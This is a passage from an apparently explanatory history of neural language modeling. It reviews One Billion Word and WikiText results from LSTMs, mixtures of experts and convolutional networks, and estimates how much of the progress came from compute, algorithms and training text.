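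Williams and colleagues had used noise-contrastive estimation, a related method that trains the network to classify each word separately as real or noise. Jozefowicz and colleagues compared the two methods on the LSTM-2048-512. Importance sampling reached a perplexity of 45 after 10 passes and 43.7 after 50, while noise-contrastive estimation reached 53 and 46.1. Testing still required the full softmax, so the reported perplexities are exact.

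The third technique computes a word's input vector from its spelling. A convolutional network slides 4,096 filters along the letters. Each filter responds to a particular letter pattern, and the network keeps only each filter's strongest response. Further layers turn these responses into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The technique cut the input parameters from 820 million to 72 million and lowered perplexity slightly, from 30.6 to 30.0. It also gave sensible vectors to words that never occurred in training. For example, the nearest neighbour of the misspelling "incerdible" was "incredible".

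Computing word vectors from spelling worked less well in the output layer, where the network has to distinguish words that look alike but differ in meaning. Using a character network for the output vectors raised perplexity from 30.0 to 39.8, an increase of 0.41 bits per word. Adding a learned correction of 128 numbers for each word lowered it to 35.8. Predicting each word letter by letter with a small LSTM gave 47.9.

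### Why parameter counts mislead

According to the abstract of the 2016 paper, perplexity fell from 51.3 to 30.0 while the number of parameters shrank by a factor of 20. Although the new model had fewer parameters, it did far more computation for each word.

The 2013 model had 20 billion parameters whether its hidden layer had 256, 512 or 1,024 units, so most of the parameters must have been weights for n-gram features. Even input and output vectors of 1,024 numbers each for every word would have accounted for only 1.6 billion. Each prediction uses very few of the n-gram weights, only those for the word sequences that have just occurred. Updating the hidden state of 1,024 units took about 1 million multiplications per word, compared with 151 million for the LSTM's recurrent layers.

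The total parameter count is just as uninformative among the LSTMs. The LSTM-512-512 has 0.82 billion parameters and a perplexity of 54.1, while the LSTM-2048-512 has 0.83 billion and a perplexity of 43.7. The second model's recurrent part is four times as large, but this hardly changes the total because nearly all the parameters are word vectors. In the best single model, the softmax alone accounts for 820 million of the 1.04 billion parameters.

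A model without word vectors can be very small. Hwang and Sung (2016), in *Character-Level Language Modeling with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks*, predicted text one character at a time, using one LSTM module that updated at every character and another that updated at every word. The model had 34.9 million parameters, 2% as many as the Kneser-Ney 5-gram, and reached a better word perplexity of 60.7. A version with 9.1 million parameters scored 83.3. The comparison with word models is approximate because those models replace the rarest words with a single token.

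### The ensemble of 2016

Jozefowicz and colleagues reached a perplexity of 26.1 by averaging ten LSTMs with tuned weights, which was 0.20 bits better than their best single model. Adding a Kneser-Ney 5-gram lowered the perplexity to 25.1. Replacing the 5-gram with an n-gram model that used skipping features, and had a perplexity of 52.9 on its own, gave the record of 23.7.

Jozefowicz and colleagues' conclusion that n-grams were of limited benefit is fair for the 5-gram, which saved 0.06 bits. But the skipping model saved 0.14 bits, about 40% of the ensemble's total advantage over the best single LSTM. Large LSTMs had not yet learned everything that could be learned from counts, even though the best LSTM beat the 5-gram on words of every frequency, and by the widest margin on rare ones.

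### Cheaper output and recurrent layers

These results required 32 graphics processors (GPUs), and other groups tried to approach them with less computation. Chen, Grangier and Auli (2015), in *Strategies for Training Large Vocabulary Neural Language Models*, had compared several ways to speed up the softmax and still judged that neural models needed far more computation than Kneser-Ney.

*Efficient softmax approximation for GPUs* (Grave, Joulin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the adaptive softmax, which uses less computation on rare words. It divides the vocabulary into a small group of frequent words and a few larger clusters of rarer ones. The network always scores the frequent words and one entry for each cluster. It scores the words inside a cluster only when necessary, using shorter vectors.

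Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 words make up 85% of the text, and the other 95,000 form one cluster. The network then computes 5,001 scores for every word in the text and another 95,000 for 15% of them, or about 19,000 on average. If the vectors in the cluster are a quarter as long, the work falls to the equivalent of about 8,600 scores with full-length vectors, about a twelfth of the original 100,000.

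Earlier class-based methods put even frequent words into classes, which made predictions 5% to 10% worse because the model had to predict both the class and the word correctly. Binary trees are inefficient on GPUs, which take about as long to score two words as to score 50. Grave and colleagues therefore used only two to five clusters. On German parliamentary text, the adaptive softmax was seven times as fast as the full softmax, with a perplexity of 40 instead of 42. On the One Billion Word benchmark, an LSTM with 2,048 units reached a perplexity of 43.9 on a single GPU, close to the LSTM-2048-512's 43.7. A second layer lowered perplexity to 39.8.

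Kuchaiev and Ginsburg (2017), in *Factorization tricks for LSTM networks*, reduced the number of weights in the recurrent layers instead. In the two-layer LSTM-8192-1024, each layer has a matrix of 67 million gate weights. Their factorized LSTM replaces this matrix with the product of two thinner ones, with 18 million weights in total. Their group LSTM divides the inputs and the state into groups, each with its own smaller matrix.

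The first version of Kuchaiev and Ginsburg's paper reported a single-model record perplexity of 23.36, which they dropped when they corrected the paper in 2018. The results table of a well-known paper on convolutional networks still lists the old figure, as 23.3. In the corrected results, after a week of training on four GPUs, the original LSTM had a perplexity of 35.1, the group LSTM 36 and the factorized LSTM 36.3. The two new designs were therefore up to 0.05 bits per word worse but needed only a third to a half of the recurrent parameters.

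### Mixtures of experts

A larger network normally needs more computing for every word. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, avoided this by placing a large set of small feedforward networks, called experts, between two LSTM layers and using only a few of them for each word. A gating network scores the experts, keeps the highest-scoring ones and turns their scores into weights with a softmax:

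y = G₁(x) E₁(x) + G₂(x) E₂(x) + …

Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and Gᵢ(x) is its weight, which is zero for every expert the gate did not select. If the gate selected two experts with scores of 2 and 1, their weights would be 0.73 and 0.27. Most of the models used four experts per word.

Without correction, the gate tends to choose the same few experts, which then get more training and are chosen even more often. Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to the gate's scores and a penalty for uneven use. Without the penalty, the busiest expert handled almost 18 times the average load, and a model with 256 experts had a perplexity of 39.8 instead of about 35.6.

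The table compares models after ten passes through the One Billion Word text. The parameters and operations exclude the word vectors and the softmax.

| Model | Parameters | Operations per word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-2048-512 | 9.4 million | 9.4 million | 44.7 |
| 4 experts, all used | 8.4 million | 8.4 million | 45.0 |
| 32 experts | 38 million | 8.4 million | 39.7 |
| 256 experts | 273 million | 8.6 million | 35.7 |
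| 4,096 experts | 4.3 billion | 8.9 million | 34.1 |
| Two-layer LSTM-8192-1024 | 151 million | 151 million | 34.7 |
| 1,024 larger experts, larger LSTMs | 4.3 billion | 34 million | 31.3 |
| 256 still larger experts and LSTMs | 4.4 billion | 143 million | 28.0 |

Increasing the number of experts from 4 to 4,096 saved 0.40 bits with almost no extra computation per word, and most of that gain came from the first 256 experts. The largest model beat the two-layer LSTM by 0.31 bits with about the same number of operations. Its perplexity of 28.0 was also lower than the 30.6 that the LSTM reached after ten times as many passes over the training data.

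Shazeer and colleagues suspected that more experts would help if there were more training text, and tested this on about 100 billion words from Google's news corpus.

| Model | After 10 billion words | After 100 billion words | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 67.1 | 45.3 | 0.57 |
| Four-layer LSTM, 512 units per layer | 54.5 | 47.0 | 0.21 |
| 65,536 experts | 38.2 | 28.9 | 0.40 |

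As the corpus grew, the small LSTM went from well ahead of the 5-gram to slightly behind it, although the 5-gram had the minor advantage of 30% more text at each stage. A 5-gram model grows with the corpus, here to 76 billion parameters, while the LSTM had the same 8.4 million recurrent parameters throughout. Mikolov had seen the same thing on smaller corpora. The model with 65,536 experts had enough capacity to keep improving with more text, but doubling the number of experts again made it slightly worse.

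### Convolutions and WikiText-103

A recurrent network must process words in order, which leaves much of a GPU idle. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016) removed the recurrence in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*. Each convolutional layer combines the vectors of a position and the few before it, so the GPU can compute all positions in a text at once. Stacking layers widens the context, so eight layers that each combine four positions cover 25 words.

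Each layer calculates two lists of values and uses one to gate the other:

output = (X∗W + b) × σ(X∗V + c)

X holds the vectors from the layer below, and ∗ denotes convolution. The sigmoid σ produces the gates, as in an LSTM. The first factor has no tanh, so the error signal passes through it without shrinking, which makes deep stacks easier to train. In tests, this form learned faster and reached lower perplexities than a version with a tanh.

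On the One Billion Word benchmark, a convolutional network trained on one GPU had a perplexity of 38.1. The two-layer LSTM of Grave and colleagues, which used the same kind of softmax, had a perplexity of 39.8, a difference of 0.06 bits per word. A larger convolutional network trained on eight GPUs reached 31.9, close to the 30.6 of the largest LSTM. At test time, a convolutional network could process a single text about 20 times as fast as an LSTM of equal perplexity. However, the convolutional network overfitted on the Penn Treebank, and Dauphin and colleagues considered it better suited to large corpora.

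The One Billion Word benchmark cannot show whether a fixed context is a handicap, because its sentences are shuffled and average only about 20 words. Partly for this reason, *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) introduced WikiText-103, whose training set contains 28,475 complete articles. The table combines results from Dauphin and colleagues and from *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*.

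| Model | WikiText-103 perplexity | Bits saved over LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 1,024 units | 48.7 | – |
| Convolutional, 8 layers | 44.9 | 0.12 |
| LSTM with cache of 100 words | 44.8 | 0.12 |
| LSTM with cache of 2,000 words | 40.8 | 0.26 |
| Convolutional, 14 layers | 37.2 | 0.39 |

The filter widths limit the 14-layer network to a context of 47 words, yet it beat an LSTM with no fixed limit, even when the LSTM had a large cache. This suggests that the LSTM made poor use of distant words and that better modeling of the nearest few dozen mattered more. The convolutional network had an advantage, though, because it trained on four GPUs and the LSTM on one. These papers include no test of a very large LSTM on WikiText-103.

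The cache results suggest the same weakness. The larger cache still reduced perplexity substantially, though only half as much as on WikiText-2. The same paper tested an LSTM on LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels whose last word people can guess only if they read the whole passage. The LSTM, trained on about 200 million words, had a perplexity of 4,088 on these last words. A cache reduced this to 138, mainly because the missing word had occurred earlier in the passage in more than 83% of cases. On ordinary passages, only 14% of which repeated the word, the cache raised perplexity from 94 to 129.

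Transformers, which can directly use any earlier word within a long window, soon did much better. *Generalization through Memorization* (2019) started from a transformer with a WikiText-103 perplexity of 18.65, about half that of the best convolutional network, and lowered it to 16.12 by looking up similar contexts in the training text.

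## How far perplexity fell per unit of training compute

Between 2013 and 2016, the best single-model perplexity on the One Billion Word benchmark fell from 51.3 to 30.0. The 2016 network trained for three weeks on 32 graphics processors, so the scores alone don't show how much of the fall came from a better method and how much from more computing. To separate the two, researchers compare methods at equal training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. They usually measure loss in nats, where a fall of 0.1 lowers perplexity by about 10%.

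### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers can train one kind of model with different amounts of compute, using larger networks and longer training at the higher amounts, and record the best loss at each. These losses form a curve that falls as compute rises. A team can lower its loss by using more compute, which moves it along this curve, or by switching to a method with a lower curve.

Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which an old method's training compute must grow to match a new method's perplexity. If the new method reaches a perplexity of 45 after one day on a given machine and the old one needs five days on the same machine, the gain is 5.

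The gain can vary with the compute budget, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function f(C). If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with C/f(C). If the old method's curve flattens out above the new method's loss, the old method can't reach that loss with any amount of compute, and the gain has no finite value.

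Jozefowicz and colleagues trained the LSTM-2048-512 with two substitutes for the full softmax, noise-contrastive estimation and importance sampling. A pass through the text took about 40 minutes with either, so the number of passes can serve as a proxy for compute. The table shows how many passes importance sampling needed to reach each perplexity, estimated by interpolation.

| Perplexity reached | Passes, noise-contrastive estimation | Passes, importance sampling | Compute-equivalent gain |
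|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 5 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 53 | 10 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 49 | 20 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 46.1 | 50 | 7.3 | 6.8 |

The gain from importance sampling rises from 4 to almost 7 as the target perplexity falls, so a single figure would mean little without the perplexity at which it applies. The gain at 43.7, the final perplexity with importance sampling, is unknown because the other method never reached that perplexity.

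### Estimating the arithmetic in a recurrent network

Few papers of this period report FLOP, but the dimensions of a network are enough for an estimate. Each weight that contributes to a prediction costs one multiplication and one addition. Passing the error back and computing the weight changes costs about twice as much again. The total is about six operations per weight per word:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

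For a transformer, N is usually the number of parameters and D the number of words or subwords in training. Both counts need adjusting for older word-level networks. The input layer looks up only one word vector at a time, so its parameters add almost no computation, and a sampled softmax uses only a small part of the output layer. D has to include every repeated pass through the text.

The LSTM-2048-512 has 9.4 million recurrent weights. Its sampled softmax scores 8,193 words with vectors of 512 numbers, which adds 4.2 million, for a total of 13.6 million. Training made 40 billion predictions in fifty passes through 0.8 billion words, so it took about 6 × 13.6 million × 40 billion, or 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Counting all 0.83 billion parameters would give a figure 60 times as high.

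The run lasted 34 hours on 32 Tesla K40 GPUs, so the compute estimate implies that each GPU performed about 0.8 trillion operations per second. That is a fifth of the K40's peak speed, a plausible rate for a recurrent network.

The same method gives rough figures for other networks in this history.

| Network | Weights used per word | Words processed | Training FLOP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
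| Feedforward network, AP News, 2003 | 10.1 million | 70 million | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 109, with trigram |
| LSTM without dropout, Penn Treebank, 2014 | 2.6 million | 12 million | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 114.5 |
| LSTM with dropout, Penn Treebank, 2014 | 51 million | 51 million | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 78.4 |
| AWD-LSTM, Penn Treebank, 2017 | 24 million | 700 million | 1 × 10¹⁷ | 57.3 |
| LSTM-2048-512, One Billion Word, 2016 | 13.6 million | 40 billion | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 43.7 |
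| Two-layer LSTM-8192-1024, One Billion Word, 2016 | 160 million | 80 billion | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 30.6 |

On the Penn Treebank, perplexity halved between the LSTM without dropout and AWD-LSTM while training compute rose about 500-fold, or a drop in loss of 0.25 nats per tenfold increase in compute. Neither method could have sustained this rate alone. Without dropout, enlarging the LSTM made it worse, so no increase in compute would have matched the gain from dropout on this corpus.

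### Why n-gram counting fits the measure badly

Training an n-gram model takes very little floating-point arithmetic. For a 5-gram model on the One Billion Word benchmark, the program increments five counts at each of 0.8 billion words, then calculates discounted probabilities for 1.1 billion n-grams. Together these steps take on the order of 10¹⁰ simple operations. Most of the work is sorting the n-grams and moving them between memory, disk and machines, which FLOP counts don't include.

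The largest recurrent network that Chelba and colleagues trained on the same text had 1,024 hidden units. Its recurrent layer alone needed about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP over ten passes, five million times as much as counting the n-grams. Perplexity fell from 67.6 to 51.3, a drop of only 0.04 nats per tenfold increase in arithmetic.

The recurrent network's total training compute is also very uncertain. A full softmax over 793,471 words would have brought it to about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than the processors could have done in the time. Chelba and colleagues mention cutting the number of output parameters by 90%, but leave the details for a later paper.

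An n-gram model also gains little from extra compute on a fixed text. Counting the text twice changes nothing, and contexts longer than five or six words help little. Its curve of perplexity against compute is close to a single point, so any method that does better has an infinite compute-equivalent gain over it, meaning that no amount of extra compute would let the n-gram model match it. Using a larger text for the n-gram model would move the point, but the comparison would no longer be on the same data.

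### Training times on the One Billion Word benchmark

Processor time includes time spent sorting and moving data, so it gives a rougher but fairer comparison. Chelba and colleagues list the hours and number of CPUs for each of their models.

| Model | Hours × CPUs | CPU-hours | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy 4-gram, hierarchical softmax | 3 × 1 | 3 | 101.3 |
| Stupid Backoff 5-gram | 0.4 × 200 | 80 | 87.9 |
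| Katz 5-gram | 2 × 100 | 200 | 79.9 |
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 3 × 100 | 300 | 67.6 |
| Binary maximum-entropy 5-gram | 1 × 5,000 | 5,000 | 115.4 |
| Recurrent, 256 units, with maximum entropy | 60 × 24 | 1,440 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent, 512 units, with maximum entropy | 120 × 24 | 2,880 | 54.5 |
| Recurrent, 1,024 units, with maximum entropy | 240 × 24 | 5,760 | 51.3 |

The largest recurrent network took 19.2 times as many CPU-hours as the Kneser-Ney model, and its loss was 0.276 nats lower, a reduction of about 0.21 nats per tenfold increase in CPU-hours. Among the recurrent networks, going from 256 to 1,024 units quadrupled the CPU-hours and lowered the loss by 0.128 nats, which is also about 0.21 nats per tenfold increase.

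Extending the recurrent networks' curve down to 300 CPU-hours, the training budget of the Kneser-Ney 5-gram, gives a perplexity of about 67, the same as the 5-gram's. This suggests that the recurrent network had no advantage at that budget. However, it could use a further 5,460 CPU-hours to lower its perplexity, which Kneser-Ney could not do with the same text. The extrapolation is long, since the smallest network already used nearly five times as many CPU-hours as the 5-gram.

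Chelba and colleagues warn that the training times may not be comparable, because they depend on the software. Programs that divide the work among many machines can handle larger texts but lose a lot of time to communication and file access. This overhead probably inflates the n-gram figures. The program that trained the recurrent networks used processor instructions that handle several numbers at once, which saves CPU-hours without changing the model. Chelba and colleagues chose settings for low perplexity and did not try to minimize training time.

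The maximum-entropy models show how large these effects can be. One took 3 CPU-hours and the other 5,000, yet the 3-hour model had the lower perplexity. The 5,000 CPU-hours also seem to exclude generating the negative examples for the binary model, which took another 7.25 hours on 500 machines. It is therefore safest to apply the figure of 0.21 nats only to the three recurrent networks, which used the same software and the same number of CPUs.

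### LSTMs on graphics processors

Jozefowicz and colleagues report training times for two LSTMs trained on the same 32 GPUs. The smaller one beat the 2013 record perplexity of 51.3 after two hours, or 64 GPU-hours. A GPU does far more arithmetic per hour than a CPU, and the amount of arithmetic used for the 2013 result is unknown, so the speedup can't be divided between the LSTM and the hardware.

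| Network | Training time | GPU-hours | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-2048-512 | 4 hours | 128 | 47.5 |
| LSTM-2048-512 | 8 hours | 256 | 45 |
| LSTM-2048-512 | 34 hours | 1,088 | 43.7 |
| Best single model | 5 days | 3,840 | 35 |
| Best single model | 10 days | 7,680 | 32.5 |
| Best single model | 3 weeks | 16,128 | 30.0 |

Between 8 and 34 hours, the smaller network improved by only 0.05 nats per tenfold increase in time. It had nearly reached the best score possible at its size, so a team with more GPU-hours would have done better to train a larger network. Going from the smaller network at 8 hours to the larger one at 5 days gave an improvement of 0.21 nats per tenfold increase. Comparing the two networks' final scores gives a higher figure, 0.32, because the smaller network improved little during much of its last day of training.

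On this benchmark, ten times as much training compute lowered the loss of recurrent networks by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 nats, which reduced perplexity by 18% to 26%. The range holds for simple recurrent networks in 2013 and for LSTMs in 2016. But it describes one corpus and a limited range of compute, and the improvement must eventually shrink as the loss approaches the entropy of the text.

### A statistical estimate from published models

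Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, tried to measure the effect of better methods across the field. They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers, published between 2012 and 2023 and scored on the Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 or WikiText-103. About 231 had a known date, perplexity, number of parameters and training text size. They kept at most three models per paper so that a few papers with long tables would not dominate. They left out models with caches and models from architecture search, which they expected to scale differently.

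They then fitted a formula in which loss depends on model size, training text and date:

L = (A/Nᵅ) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/Dᵝ) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

N is the number of parameters, D is the size of the training text, Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The first term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited text. Better methods shrink the terms at constant yearly rates, a and b. A and B have separate values for each benchmark. The formula adapts a scaling law for transformers, but omits that law's constant for the irreducible loss because the data were not sufficient to estimate it precisely.

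The fitted values are β = 0.030 and b = 0.038, so a year of progress shrinks the text term by 3.7%. Shrinking it as much by adding text would take e^(0.038/0.030), or about 3.5, times as much text. The estimated progress in the size term is almost zero. With compute proportional to N × D, a year of better methods is therefore equivalent to about 3.5 times as much compute, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every 6.6 months.

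Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on many random resamples of the data and got a median halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Combining many versions of the formula gave 7.5 months. Their headline figure is a halving about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. They attribute even more of the improvement to larger models and texts.

That interval implies very different amounts of progress in the years before the transformer. From 2012 to 2017, halving every 8 months would cut the required compute about 180-fold. Halving every 22 months would cut it less than 7-fold, and halving every 2 months would cut it about a billionfold, which is not credible. The range is wide partly because the calculation divides one small number by another. If β were 0.050 instead of 0.030, with b unchanged, a year of progress would be equivalent to using 2.1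 times as much compute instead of 3.5 times.

In this model, a year of better methods lowers perplexity by around 10%, or log-perplexity by 0.1 nats. By comparison, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on the company's own code fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since early 2026.

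### The years before 2017

Ho and colleagues also let the rate of progress change once, trying the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the change in every case, but usually only slightly. The difference was very pronounced only for 2017. They show the two rates in a graph but don't give the figures. They conclude that the evidence for a sharp acceleration is weak, because moving the change by a year in either direction removes most of the difference.

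The dataset has few models from before 2017, and the early papers often omit the number of parameters. Bigger models and better methods also tended to appear at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

The 127 models that were not transformers, mostly recurrent networks, do not give a precise rate of progress on their own. In the first version of Ho and colleagues' paper, the central estimate for this group is that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.8 months, close to the result for all models, but the 95% interval runs from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that the compute needed grew, so the data do not even establish that the methods improved. The revised conference version gives no central estimate, only a 90% interval from −11.7 to 8.0 months. The similarity between 8.8 months and the overall figure is therefore no evidence that the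 rate was the same before the transformer.

Another problem with the Penn Treebank results is that Ho and colleagues define D as the size of the training text, regardless of the number of passes. D is therefore 930,000 words both for the LSTM of 2014, which was trained for 13 passes, and for AWD-LSTM, which was trained for 750. By that definition, AWD-LSTM used about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP instead of 10¹⁷. Because the formula has no term for the extra passes, their effect can be attributed to better methods if the number of passes rises over the years.

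Ho and colleagues tested other definitions. When they counted every word processed, including repeats, the median estimate was 3.0 months, with an interval from 0.9 to 22.0. When they also assumed a single pass for models with no reported number of passes, the median was 1.7 months and the interval included negative values. Counting repeats made the estimates noisier and the implied progress unexpectedly faster. They kept the original definition because repeated passes bring diminishing returns, and some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes.

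### Criticism of the constant rate

In *Note on selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* (2025), Parker Whitfill objected to this estimation method because researchers do not choose compute budgets at random. If they decide how much compute to use partly according to how good a training method is, a statistical fit can confuse the effect of the compute with the effect of the training method. An error in the estimated return to compute then causes an error in the estimated rate of progress, as the example with β shows. Gundlach and colleagues report that Whitfill's conclusion could lower the estimated progress by about an order of magnitude.

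Another objection is that a better method may not be worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Jack Sanderson and colleagues divided advances into those whose benefit depends on compute and those whose benefit does not. According to Gundlach and colleagues, they measured gains of about 1.7-fold from components of the transformer such as layer normalization. For the change from LSTMs to transformers, they estimated a gain of 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP and suggested that it might grow with scale.

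In Ho and colleagues' formula, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain varies little with the amount of training compute, because the formula represents the transformer as a constant percentage cut in loss. They estimate this cut at 5.4%, which gives a gain of 8.4-fold at 10²² FLOP and 9.6-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Measuring the gap between LSTMs and transformers

Gundlach and colleagues studied the question experimentally, in results first published in November 2025 and since revised. They started from an extrapolation by Ho and colleagues, in which better methods between 2014 and 2023 were worth 22,000 times as much compute. Ho and colleagues had cautioned that no pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold.

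The baseline was an ordinary one-layer LSTM that followed the recipe Melis and colleagues tuned in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues trained versions with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters on web text and compared them with transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design at several sizes. They also removed dropout, because each network trained on its text only once and had little chance to overfit. In a test with 64 hidden units, dropout raised the LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5 nats, although it had been the largest single improvement on the Penn Treebank.

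For each design, they took the best loss at each budget, subtracted an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, and fitted a curve:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so a tenfold increase in compute removes 14% of the LSTM's reducible loss and 19% of the transformer's. The gap between them widens as compute grows.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 nats above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats above it. The exponents imply that the transformer's efficiency gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute budget grows tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the gain to about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had earlier found a similar gain, 61-fold, between a 2014 translation model and a 2017 transformer.

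On these curves, the saving in nats from a tenfold increase in compute shrinks as the loss falls. For the LSTM, a reduction of about 14% saves 0.49 nats at a loss of 3.4 nats and 0.36 at a loss of 2.5. The 0.2 to 0.3 nats measured on the One Billion Word benchmark come from a different text and much larger networks, whose loss had already fallen further.

Later changes to the transformer made little difference to its exponent. Removing four of them, including the newer activation function and position encoding, gave an exponent of 0.089. Together, the four changes were equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly the same factor at every budget tested.

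### Slow progress at small scale

At budgets of around 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, including the switch from the LSTM, together had the same effect as only 7.9 times as much compute. Multiplying the gains from each change would have given 21.7 times, so the gains overlapped, much as Goodman had found with additions to n-gram models. Even including generous estimates from other papers for better data, tokenizers and mixtures of experts, the total stayed below 100-fold.

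The extrapolated total gain is very different at the largest compute budgets, reaching 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a budget typical of 2023. The change from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and amount of training text contributes another factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these two factors account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

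| Training compute | Estimated gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP, tested changes only | 7.9-fold |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | about 20-fold |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3,360-fold |

A 20-fold gain in a decade is slower than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would bring. The recurrent networks of 2014 to 2017 mostly used between 10¹⁴ and 10²⁰ FLOP, so the slow end of the range of gains is more relevant to them. The scale effect might also explain part of the faster progress that Ho and colleagues found after 2017. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, increases in training compute would raise the measured gain over older models every year, even without new ideas.

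Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Any report of a rate of progress should therefore state the baseline as well as the compute budget.

The curves fit the results closely, so the widening gap is well measured, but the totals at large budgets depend on extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. A 25% smaller difference between the two exponents would reduce the 3,360-fold total to 485-fold, and a 25% larger one would raise it to nearly 36,000-fold. More tuning might also improve the LSTM, since researchers have spent far more effort on scaling transformers. But the networks read only 128 tokens at a time, which probably hid some of the transformer's advantage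 with long contexts.

### The steps that led to the LSTM

Gundlach and colleagues did not test the steps that led to the LSTM, so their results don't measure the gain from n-grams to feedforward networks or from simple recurrent networks to LSTMs. They note that many later LSTM variants brought little benefit, and that the baseline they used would have been available in 2012.

The large-corpus results allow a rough estimate for the last of these. In Jozefowicz and colleagues' tests, the LSTM's advantage over a simple recurrent network of comparable size was roughly 0.1 nats. If ten times as much training lowers the loss by 0.2 to 0.3 nats, using the LSTM was equivalent to using two to three times as much compute. Importance sampling was equivalent to a larger increase in compute in the LSTM-2048-512 experiment, although it changed only how the output layer was trained.

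Mixtures of experts had a larger effect by this measure. Shazeer and colleagues' model with 4,096 experts slightly outperformed the two-layer LSTM after the same number of passes through the training data, using a seventeenth of the operations per word outside the softmax. The overall saving was somewhat smaller, because the softmax adds several million operations to both models. Each of these gains comes from a single corpus and a particular compute budget, so multiplying them would not give a reliable total for the period.

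## Whether the gains came from better algorithms or more text

Training texts grew along with training compute. Rosenfeld's largest in 1994 had 38 million words, and by 2006 Google was counting word sequences in a trillion words of text. Some of the progress in language modeling could therefore have come from the text. More text contains more of the word sequences that appear in the test text. Training text that is closer to the test text in topic and style can also lower perplexity, even at the same length. Better algorithms, such as Kneser-Ney smoothing and dropout, make better use of the same text.

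### The two arguments

The argument for text rests on two premises: almost any model improves with more text of the same kind, and a better method mainly compensates for missing data, so its advantage should shrink as data accumulates. If both hold, and corpora grew many thousandfold, then most of the gains came from more text, and better methods only brought them sooner. Goodman's caches and word classes fit this pattern, since both reduced entropy by fewer bits on larger training sets.

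The case for better algorithms rests partly on benchmarks where perplexity fell by more than half while the training text stayed the same. The other premise is that extra text helps only if a model can use it. A 5-gram model cannot use a word six positions back, however large the corpus. On this view, a better method can become more valuable as the text grows, as sentence mixtures did in Goodman's experiments.

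Both sides can accept most of the same results but disagree about whether a better method's advantage shrinks or grows with more text. They also often try to explain different things. A benchmark with a fixed training text shows what researchers achieved without new data, while a commercial translation system could use all the text its owners could collect.

### What a doubling of the text was worth

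Three experiments described earlier tested the same kinds of model on different amounts of text. Dividing the bits each model saved by the number of times the text doubled gives its average gain per doubling.

| Experiment and model | Training words | Perplexity | Bits saved per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld, trigram | 1 million to 38 million | 269 to 105 | 0.26 |
| Rosenfeld, trigram with maximum entropy and caches | 1 million to 38 million | 163 to 71 | 0.23 |
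| Mikolov, Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 223,000 to 37 million | 415 to 212 | 0.13 |
| Mikolov, 5-gram with recurrent network | 223,000 to 37 million | 333 to 133 | 0.18 |
| Shazeer, Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 10 billion to 100 billion | 67.1 to 45.3 | 0.17 |
| Shazeer, small LSTM | 10 billion to 100 billion | 54.5 to 47.0 | 0.06 |
| Shazeer, 65,536 experts | 10 billion to 100 billion | 38.2 to 28.9 | 0.12 |

The test texts and vocabularies differ, so only rows from the same experiment are comparable. Extra text helped slightly less with Rosenfeld's additions, as we would expect if the gains came from more text, but it helped more with Mikolov's recurrent network. In Shazeer's experiment, the 5-gram improved more with each doubling of the training text than either neural model did, because it was the only model whose size grew with the corpus.

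### N-grams from trillions of words

Google went furthest in using more text. Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* reported in 2006 that the company had found "there's no data like more data" and had enlarged its training corpus by three orders of magnitude, to a trillion words from public web pages.

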